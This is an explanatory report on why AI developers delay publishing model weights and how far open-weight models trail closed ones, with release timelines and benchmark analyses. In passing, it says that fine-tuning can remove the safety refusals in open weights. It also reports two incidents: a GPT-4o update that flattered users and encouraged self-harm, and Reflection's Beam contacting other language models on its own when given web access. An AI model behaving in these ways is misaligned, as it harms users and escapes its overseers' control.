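# Delaying Open Release of AI Model Weights When Rivals Release Theirs Within Months

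## What is a release lag, and why would a developer hold back model weights?

Some developers of large AI models keep a model under their own control and sell access to it over the internet, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest systems. Others let anyone download the model and run it, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba do with many of theirs. A developer can also sell access first and publish the model weeks or months later, and the time between the two is the release lag. Developers who give a safety reason for the lag want to keep a new and possibly dangerous ability behind their own controls for a while. People dispute what this achieves, because other developers now publish comparable models within months.

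### Weights, open and closed

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into numbers and runs them through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers that the model applies to its input at each step. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the output becomes useful. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and large enough computers can run the model.

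People can use a closed model only through an app, a website, or an API that its developer controls. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some developers let customers train a closed model further on their own data without giving them the weights. A few projects publish the training data and code along with the weights, but most publishers release only the weights, sometimes under a restrictive licence, so careful writers say "open-weight" and keep "open-source" for the fuller kind of release.

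Whether people can download a model's weights matters more for risk than what its licence allows. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown publicly as of a given date. A base model is one that others adapt or train further to build their own. An open-weight model is a convenient base model because the builder doesn't need continuing permission from the company that trained it.

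### What publication gives

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A firm with a poor internet connection can run it offline. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a provider cannot change or retire a model the user already holds, and that the user pays only for the computing.

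Open weights also let anyone fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. People can adapt it to uses where the original developer saw no market, such as a minority language or legal drafting. Researchers can examine the model's internals, which they cannot do through a chat window. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, notes that the field knows how shallow many models' refusals of harmful requests are only because researchers could study open weights directly.

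Few participants in the debate deny these benefits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its strongest models closed, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The disagreement is about whether and when developers should release the weights of models that do have such capabilities.

### What publication ends

Safeguards are measures against misuse. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests. If the model is closed, the developer can also filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use, check who its customers are, ban accounts, fix weaknesses as they are found and, as a last resort, take the model offline. All of these except the trained refusals require users to reach the model through the developer, which they no longer have to do once the weights are public. A publisher can bundle a filter with the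 download, but the person running the model can switch it off.

A model's trained refusals are released along with its weights, but they offer weak protection. Refusals are learned behavior stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further to remove them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make this burdensome. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

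People who want to misuse a model don't all need the skill to remove its safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how one capable team can strip the safeguards and put the altered version online for everyone else. Their account carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes weights itself. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of altered versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is a more promising defence, since nobody can unlock what a model never learned. But a user can still give such a model the missing documents and ask it to work from them.

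People regularly trick closed models into answering requests they should refuse, but the developer can respond by replacing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published the same year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw that model. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, had said before the release that "this one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

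Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers. But deletion does not remove copies already on private disks, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it can never take them back. Waiting too long is therefore a mistake it can still correct, although researchers and users will have missed out in the meantime, while releasing too early is permanent. Most of the argument for a release lag rests on this asymmetry.

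### The lag and the gap

The release lag is the time a developer chooses to wait between first offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. It differs from the capability gap, which is the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one in reaching the same level of performance. No single developer sets the gap, which depends on how much money and computing power each developer has, how quickly methods spread, and who publishes.

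An invented example shows how the two come apart.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Developer A offers its new model as a paid service. No other model performs as well. |
| 1 July | Developer B publishes the weights of a model that performs as well as A's. |
| 1 December | Developer A publishes the weights of its model. |

A's release lag is nine months. The capability gap at the level A reached in March is four months, because B matched that level in July. If A had waited until the following March to release, its lag would have grown to a year, but the gap would have stayed the same.

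A can shorten the gap, though. If it had published on 1 May, its model would have been the first open one at that level, and the gap would have been two months. If L is A's release lag and R is the time until another developer publishes an equal model, the capability gap at that level is min(L, R), the smaller of the two. A developer acting alone can therefore shorten the gap by publishing early, but can't extend it beyond R by publishing late.

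In practice, the size of the gap depends on the test, since a model may match another at writing code but trail it at biology. AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyberattack tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

The release lag also excludes any time a developer spends testing a model before anyone outside can use it. For example, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Such testing can catch problems the developer knows to look for, but it provides no evidence about what the public will do with the model.

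### The case for waiting

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser. Engineers can use such a model to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it to find and exploit the same ones. If both get the model on the same day, an attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while engineers have to patch them all. It therefore matters a great deal who gets the model first, and only a developer that still controls access can decide that.

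Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to a model before the public had it. Thinking Machines compare this with an old custom in computer security, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before announcing it. AISI uses "preparation time" to mean the period when defenders can use a capability before it is available to everyone without safeguards.

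Hosting a model before releasing its weights also shows the developer how people try to misuse it, including in ways that pre-release tests may not have covered. The developer can tighten its safeguards in response and judge how much harm they prevent before giving them up. This evidence will be incomplete, because people planning serious attacks have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, but the developer would learn less by publishing the weights on the first day.

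The developer then publishes the weights, once defenders have fixed the worst vulnerabilities and the capability is no longer new. By this point the weights add little to what people can already do, and the hospital, the minority-language developer and the safety researcher all get the benefits of openness some months late. On this view, a release lag postpones those benefits without giving any of them up, unlike a policy of keeping models closed for good.

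Thinking Machines, which makes this case most fully, does not tie the lag to a fixed number of months. It would widen access in steps, from a limited group to a monitored public service to open weights, and take each step only when the evidence supports it. A model too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough later without any change to the model, because the defences around it have improved. Thinking Machines admits a tension in the plan, since defenders learn by working with capable models, but widening access to help them learn always lets in more people who might do harm. It has not yet said what evidence should be enough to move from one step to the next, which leaves much to the judgement of the company that holds the weights.

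In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months. It held back the larger versions for fear of uses such as fake news. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse by the end of that period, which is equally consistent with the caution having worked and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

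Safety is seldom the only motive for a delay. While a model stays closed, only its developer can sell access to it, and Özcan and colleagues list protecting a competitive advantage among the legitimate reasons for keeping parts of a model private. An outsider who sees only the release dates cannot tell whether a developer waited for safety or for revenue. The developer also doesn't fully control how long the lag lasts. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights leaked after 12 days.

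All of this applies only if the developer has something people cannot download elsewhere, which is sometimes the case. Some observers think ordinary competition already provides enough time. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, writes in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) that it is a "total blessing" that open developers need 6 to 18 months to reproduce what a closed laboratory can do. This delay is the capability gap, which exists without any company choosing it. AISI's figure of four to seven months, which covers only cyber tasks, is much shorter.

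At other times, the developer's model is not unique. Özcan and colleagues observe that OpenAI did extra testing before releasing gpt-oss, but within weeks of the release DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. In the hypothetical timeline, Developer A withholds its weights from July to December while anyone can download an equally capable model. If others publish first, what reasons remain for waiting?

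## Which developers have delayed their weights, and for how long?

Developers still delay releasing their weights even though rivals publish comparable ones, but most wait only a few weeks. In the table below, the companies with shorter waits are Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China, Mistral in France and the American start-up Reflection AI, all of which publish their leading models. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have waited longer. OpenAI's gpt-oss has no release lag because OpenAI did not sell access to it before publishing the weights, but OpenAI did postpone the release, citing safety.

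| Developer and model | First offered as a service | Weights published | Lag in days | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 2 | 2024 | August 2025 | more than 230 | xAI opens older models after newer ones settle |
| xAI, Grok 3 | February 2025 | still unpublished around August 2026 | more than 500 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | not before the weights | August 2025 | 0 | Postponed for more safety tests |
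| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | late July 2026 | 15 or fewer | Unclear |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 | Added safety training |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | mid-August 2026 | about two weeks later | about 14 | Unclear |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 5 October 2026, to a waitlist | 16 October 2026 | 11 | Final safety testing |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | 23 | Unclear |

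### Meta's turn away from open weights, and back

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) credits the models with giving Meta influence over AI development even while rivals earned more by selling access. On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed model. *Life After Llama*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described this as a pivot away from open weights. In May Alexandr Wang, who leads the labs, said Muse Spark was not ready for open release.

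Meta's safety evidence gives that remark some support. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risk acceptable for one setting, the company's chat assistant Meta AI. Meta later tested a variant that reasons longer before answering. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* states that, for both versions, tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology. Meta relied on its safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If those safeguards included filters or monitoring, publishing the weights would have removed them and part of the reason for calling the risk acceptable.

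The plan had changed by August. On the 5th Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, which *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) describes as an update focused on coding. *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that customers could use it through Meta's API straight away. Five days later Meta announced that it would publish the weights of that version, which Nolan called the company's most advanced model on the market at the time. The announcement accompanied a 6,500-word essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in favour of American open models.

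Meta had better models by the time it published the weights it had promised. It began offering Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). In October it unveiled two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open a few days later, on 15 October. The order of these releases fits Wang's statement that Meta does not generally open its most advanced models.

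Meta gave the open model a new name, so outsiders have had to infer which version it is. Some suspected that it was version 1.3, damaged by safety training. Lambert thinks it much more likely that Meta added safety training to version 1.2. Wang had said that the company was preparing to open 1.2, and the file name of the picture at the top of Meta's announcement includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". If the model is 1.2, the safety training lowered its score by only one point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The lag would be 71 days from the hosted release of 1.2, or 43 days if the open model is 1.3. The original Muse Spark was 190 days old by then, but Meta never published its weights.

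Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra post-training, meaning further training after the main run, because open weights carry risks of their own. The documentation on the download page, which Lambert quotes, says this was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without other safeguards, though Meta still recommends that developers add their own. The training matters because people can now run the model where no company is monitoring it, and Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers are enough. If Casper and colleagues are right about trained safeguards in general, people can also undo the added training.

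Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's framework for the most severe risks. Meta put detailed results on the download page and promised a full evaluation report soon, so anyone could download the model before outside experts could read that report.

The licence also limits what people may do with the weights. According to Lambert, anyone who uses the model in a product must display "Built with Muse", and a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model. Users must accept a list of forbidden uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train models on those outputs. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

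### xAI's old models

xAI publishes the weights of models that it has already replaced. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) traces the practice to Grok 1, which the company opened in 2024. In August 2025 Musk announced that xAI had opened Grok 2.5, its top model of 2024. The files carry the name Grok 2, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* noted. He added that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, a promise that Alomar (2025), in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*, also reported.

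Six months from then was February 2026. On 8 February, someone asked Musk on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly wrote that this fulfilled his pledge, but he had only repeated it. A year after the original promise, when Grok 3 had been on sale for about eighteen months, xAI had still not published the weights, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. That is weak evidence, but it is very unlikely that xAI could have published such a model without people noticing.

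Weights this old attract few users. At one point, xAI's download page for Grok 2 showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had several hundred times as many. None of the hosting companies linked to the site was offering Grok 2. Age is only part of the explanation. The Grok 2 licence allows free research and non-commercial use, but it forbids using the model to develop or train other large AI models, which is one of the main reasons to want a base model.

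### Waits of a few weeks

OpenAI set no new date when it postponed gpt-oss, but it published the weights a few weeks later, in August 2025.

Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, its first model, eleven days after announcing it, along with its post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). It announced Beam on 5 October 2026 (CNA, *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*). Beam was still in final red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). A select group of users could get early access through a waitlist. Reflection had trained a separate version of the model for safety and combined it with the main one through distillation, which means training one model on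 the outputs of another. When Beam had web access, it began looking up other language models and sending them questions, and Help Net Security advises users to log such behaviour.

Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them 23 days later, on 29 October, according to *Mistral Large 4* on the Austrian news site news.at. The delay may be new for the company, which released the previous model in the series, Mistral Large 3, with open weights from the start. Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real cyberattacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. In its own tests, the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. Mistral could have done some of this work during the preview, but it was also able to sell access throughout.

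Chinese developers' delays were about as short. Lambert dates Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, and its weights followed before the end of the month. He dates Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to 18 August, and Z.AI held back the weights for about two weeks. Z.AI helped to write the risk framework by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, so a final safety check is plausible. But two weeks is also long enough to earn some revenue from the launch and let hosting companies prepare, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which of these explains the delay.

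Open developers have a commercial reason to keep the delay short. Lambert notes that Reflection and Mistral had announced their models' scores but not yet released the weights when Meta released the weights of a stronger model. By the time Reflection and Mistral released theirs, users already had something better to download.

### Safety or sales

Release dates alone don't reveal a developer's motive, but what it could earn while it waited is a clue. OpenAI earned nothing from gpt-oss by postponing it, so its explanation is easy to believe, though the company may also have wanted to protect its reputation or the sales of its other models. Beam's waitlist can't have brought in much either. xAI's motive looks commercial, because it opened Grok 2 after moving its customers to newer models, and Musk promised to open Grok 3 after a stated period without mentioning any safety test it had to pass.

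Commercial interests and safety work could both explain Meta's delay. Publishing the weights in August would have let other companies sell access to Meta's best model at once. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, but by then Meta had newer models to sell, so it had much less to lose. The additional safety training also took some time. Wang told Axios in September that Meta had not had to pause any work over safety concerns, which is weak evidence against a serious problem having delayed the weights. The date Meta finished the training and tests would be better evidence of its motives. If the model was ready in early September and Meta held it back until Muse Wonder was out, the rest of the wait was probably commercial.

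Licences give a developer another way to protect its income. Meta requires a separate agreement from large companies, and Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service. These terms are hard to enforce against someone running a model privately, but easier to enforce against hosting companies, which have to advertise what they sell. A developer that worries only about losing hosting revenue could therefore publish its weights on the first day and rely on the licence.

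The safety reasons in the table all concern the developer's work on its own model, not giving defenders time to prepare. Mistral comes nearest to giving defenders time, because it gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised version of Large 4. But 23 days is a short time to find and repair flaws in other people's software.

Some developers withhold weights with no planned release date. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, and OpenAI kept its stronger models closed when it released gpt-oss. Meta now does something similar with Muse Wonder. Even Mistral launched a model, Mistral Medium 3, in May 2025 without publishing its weights, although customers could run it on their own servers (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*).

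## How far behind the best closed models are the best open ones?

Withholding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until someone else publishes an equal model. Estimates from 2026 put that wait at about three to ten months for general ability. They vary so much because people use different tests and rules for deciding when an open model has caught up.

### Turning test scores into months

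The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 126 on this scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch AI used these scores to measure the capability gap between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, its researchers did the following:

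1. They found the highest-scoring open-weight model available on that day.
2. They looked back over the models that had led the index and found the last date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open model.
3. They counted the days since that date.

They then averaged the daily figures.

The result depends on what "significantly better" means. Every score is an estimate from a limited set of test results. To see how much the scores could vary, Epoch redrew its results at random many times, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculated the scores each time. If the open model beat a former leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

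A few of the scores in Epoch's data are enough to work through one day, 20 April 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Released | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Closed | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Closed | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Closed | 157.7 |
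| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Open | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. If an open model had to beat the former leader's score, the gap among these models would be five months, from 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, to 20 April. Epoch's rule is more lenient. Its margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the recalculations may not show a significant difference between that model and GPT-5.2 Pro. If they don't, but GPT-5.3 Codex is significantly better than Kimi K2.6, the gap starts on 5 February and is about two and a half months.

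The lenient rule is useful because a strict one can make the gap depend on a tiny difference in score. On the previous day, the best open model in the table was GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 to GPT-5's 150.00. Under a strict rule, that difference of 0.06 points meant GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, and the gap was more than eight months. But the lenient rule also favors open models that have taken fewer tests, because their wider margins of error make it easier for them to count as level with a better model.

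Epoch found an average gap of four months over the whole period, or six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher.

### Do four months and eight points agree?

Epoch also measured the gap in points, which is simpler. It subtracted the best open score from the best overall score on each day and averaged the differences. The average was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

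The two figures seem inconsistent at first. The best score has risen by about 15 ECI points a year since 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about 6.4 months. Epoch describes 8 points as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the lenient rule. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up even if it beats a former leader in only 5 per cent of recalculations, when it is probably still worse than that leader. The strict version of the calculation gives six months, close to 6.4. Four months is therefore roughly how long it takes until test results no longer show with confidence that the open model is worse, and six months is the better estimate of how long it takes an open model to score as well.

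### From sixteen months to four

Open models took much longer to catch up with GPT-4. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, and it scored two points higher. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, from October 2025, counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up about 14 months after GPT-4, because its score of 125 was not significantly different from GPT-4's 126.

Llama 3.1 405B had passed GPT-4, and Epoch rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. For about seven weeks, there was no measurable gap. This was partly because the closed developers had slowed down. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis note that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

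The gap reopened in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the full o1 model beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model on these tests at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. DeepSeek closed much of the gap in January 2025, when it published its own reasoning model, R1.

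Epoch's October 2025 analysis found that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This average can be much shorter than the time open models took to match GPT-4 because it covers every score level they had reached, and they reached some later levels soon after closed models did.

Epoch calls the 2026 gap of four months slightly larger than the earlier one, but the evidence for an increase is weak. The 90 per cent interval for the October figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. Epoch also calculated the two averages differently: in October it measured the time between the open and closed curves at each score, while in May it measured the gap on each day. It also warned in October that it had probably overestimated the latest gap, because it had not yet scored newer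 open models such as gpt-oss-120b.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open language models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era. They identify three eras, choose a few benchmarks that people cared about in each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. In the reasoning era, a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

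Three eras are very little data for a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that choosing where each era starts is a matter of judgement. They measure how long a particular lead lasts, which can shrink even when open models are far behind the newest closed ones. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Public and private questions

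Developers can train on a benchmark's published questions, either on purpose or by accident when the questions appear in text from the web. They can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. A model's score then rises by more than its ability to do other work. Epoch gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may understate the true gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks that keep their questions private.

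A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match scores first reached by closed models, usually at intervals of 5 percentage points. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the eight benchmarks with private questions and about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

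The result is based on about 110 of these crossings. Many benchmarks had not tested every important model, so each first open model listed had to be checked to judge whether it would still have been first if they had. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those judgements, and the analysts overruled it in some cases.

Some private benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service and run the open model through another hosting company instead. Such testing is common, and Epoch's data include runs of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks and GLM-4.7 through Together, two American hosts. But hosts sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to notice. Some questions are also less private than they seem. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and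 if this raised closed models' scores, it exaggerated their lead.

The gap between the best open model and the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index went from 3 points to 12 when the index changed in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced on 23 October, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which gives 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. On that version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra 57.

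The models had not changed, so the whole increase came from the choice of tests. Private tests can't explain all of it, because Artificial Analysis also dropped three benchmarks and added harder ones in coding and science. In Moonshot's own results, reproduced in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the gap varies widely by subject. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On a related set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 38.1 and Opus 63.3.

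The public-question problem may also have affected Moonshot's results. On the full version of Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very difficult academic questions, Kimi scored 51 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 54. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, Kimi dropped to 39 and Astra rose to 66. Perhaps Kimi had learned some published answers, including wrong ones to faulty questions that the refined version leaves out. But the refined questions may also differ in difficulty, and these scores alone can't show why the gap widened.

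Open models do not trail on every private test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark of real programming work, the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7 per cent, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026).

### Other reasons the estimates differ

Cloutier and colleagues count the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 as matching o1-preview, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that this version, though improved, still had not caught up with o1 on a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models unusual machine-learning problems that they are unlikely to have seen before, while the SemiAnalysis article's benchmarks for the reasoning era include well-known mathematics contests. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, and 11 months after o1-preview they had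 still not matched that advance. The WeirdML analysis stresses that it is based on very little data.

The estimated gap also depends on which days are measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis scores from 17 June and considers only open models that beat every earlier open model, 23 out of 324. For each one, it finds the first closed model with at least the same score and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, for example, came out 3.4 months after GPT-5.4. This method measures open developers at their best, when they have just released a record-breaking model. Epoch's daily average also includes the weeks in between, when the best open model is getting older.

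The same calculation gives different gaps on different indexes. The widest gap in yaroslavvb's data is for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which was 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, the first closed models to beat DeepSeek-V3 were o1-preview and o1-mini, released about three and a half months before it. Artificial Analysis scored old models on new, difficult tests, and yaroslavvb points out that most of them did so badly that their order is unreliable. Epoch's index draws on many benchmarks from different periods, so it is better suited to comparing older models.

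These methods all miss models that nobody outside the company has tested. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Measured from the end of training, the closed developers' lead would be months longer, though open developers also need some time to prepare a release.

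### The position in November 2026

Epoch had not published a newer estimate of the general gap by late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower results from the autumn. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. In October, they were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* presents the October figure as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch measured only cyber ability.

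The most recent general scores come from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the standings for April, yaroslavvb's data gives them for June, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives them for July. Tom's Hardware reports the November scores.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
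|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5, 61 | Kimi K3, 57 | 4 |
| 27 October (version 5) | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis changed the index during the year, so the rows before October can't be compared directly with the last two. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score hardly moved between October and November, which suggests that those two rows are on roughly the same scale. The increase in the gap from 12 to 18 therefore seems real. It came almost entirely from Claude Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also puts at 65. Since October, Artificial Analysis has published a second measure, the Progress Index, which is meant to track models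 over time on one continuous scale.

In October the company listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, but Moonshot did not publish its weights until 5 November. According to Yang, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 shared the lead with 32 points among models whose weights were available on 27 October. Counting only those models, the gap was 26 points instead of 12.

Few people can run the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on their own computer, because its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which is small enough to run locally, scored 20 on the Intelligence Index in November. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models for consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the frontier, but it has not repeated the estimate for the latest models.

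### Why points and months move differently

The number of months that an 18-point gap represents depends on how fast closed models improve. If the best closed score rises steadily by v points a month, and the best open model matches the closed leader's score from T months ago, the gap in points is G = v × T. For example, if open models stay six months behind and closed models improve by 1.25 points a month, the gap is 7.5 points. If closed models improve twice as fast, the gap grows to 15 points, even though open models are still six months behind. A growing gap in points may therefore mean that open developers are falling further behind in time, or only that open and closed models are both improving faster.

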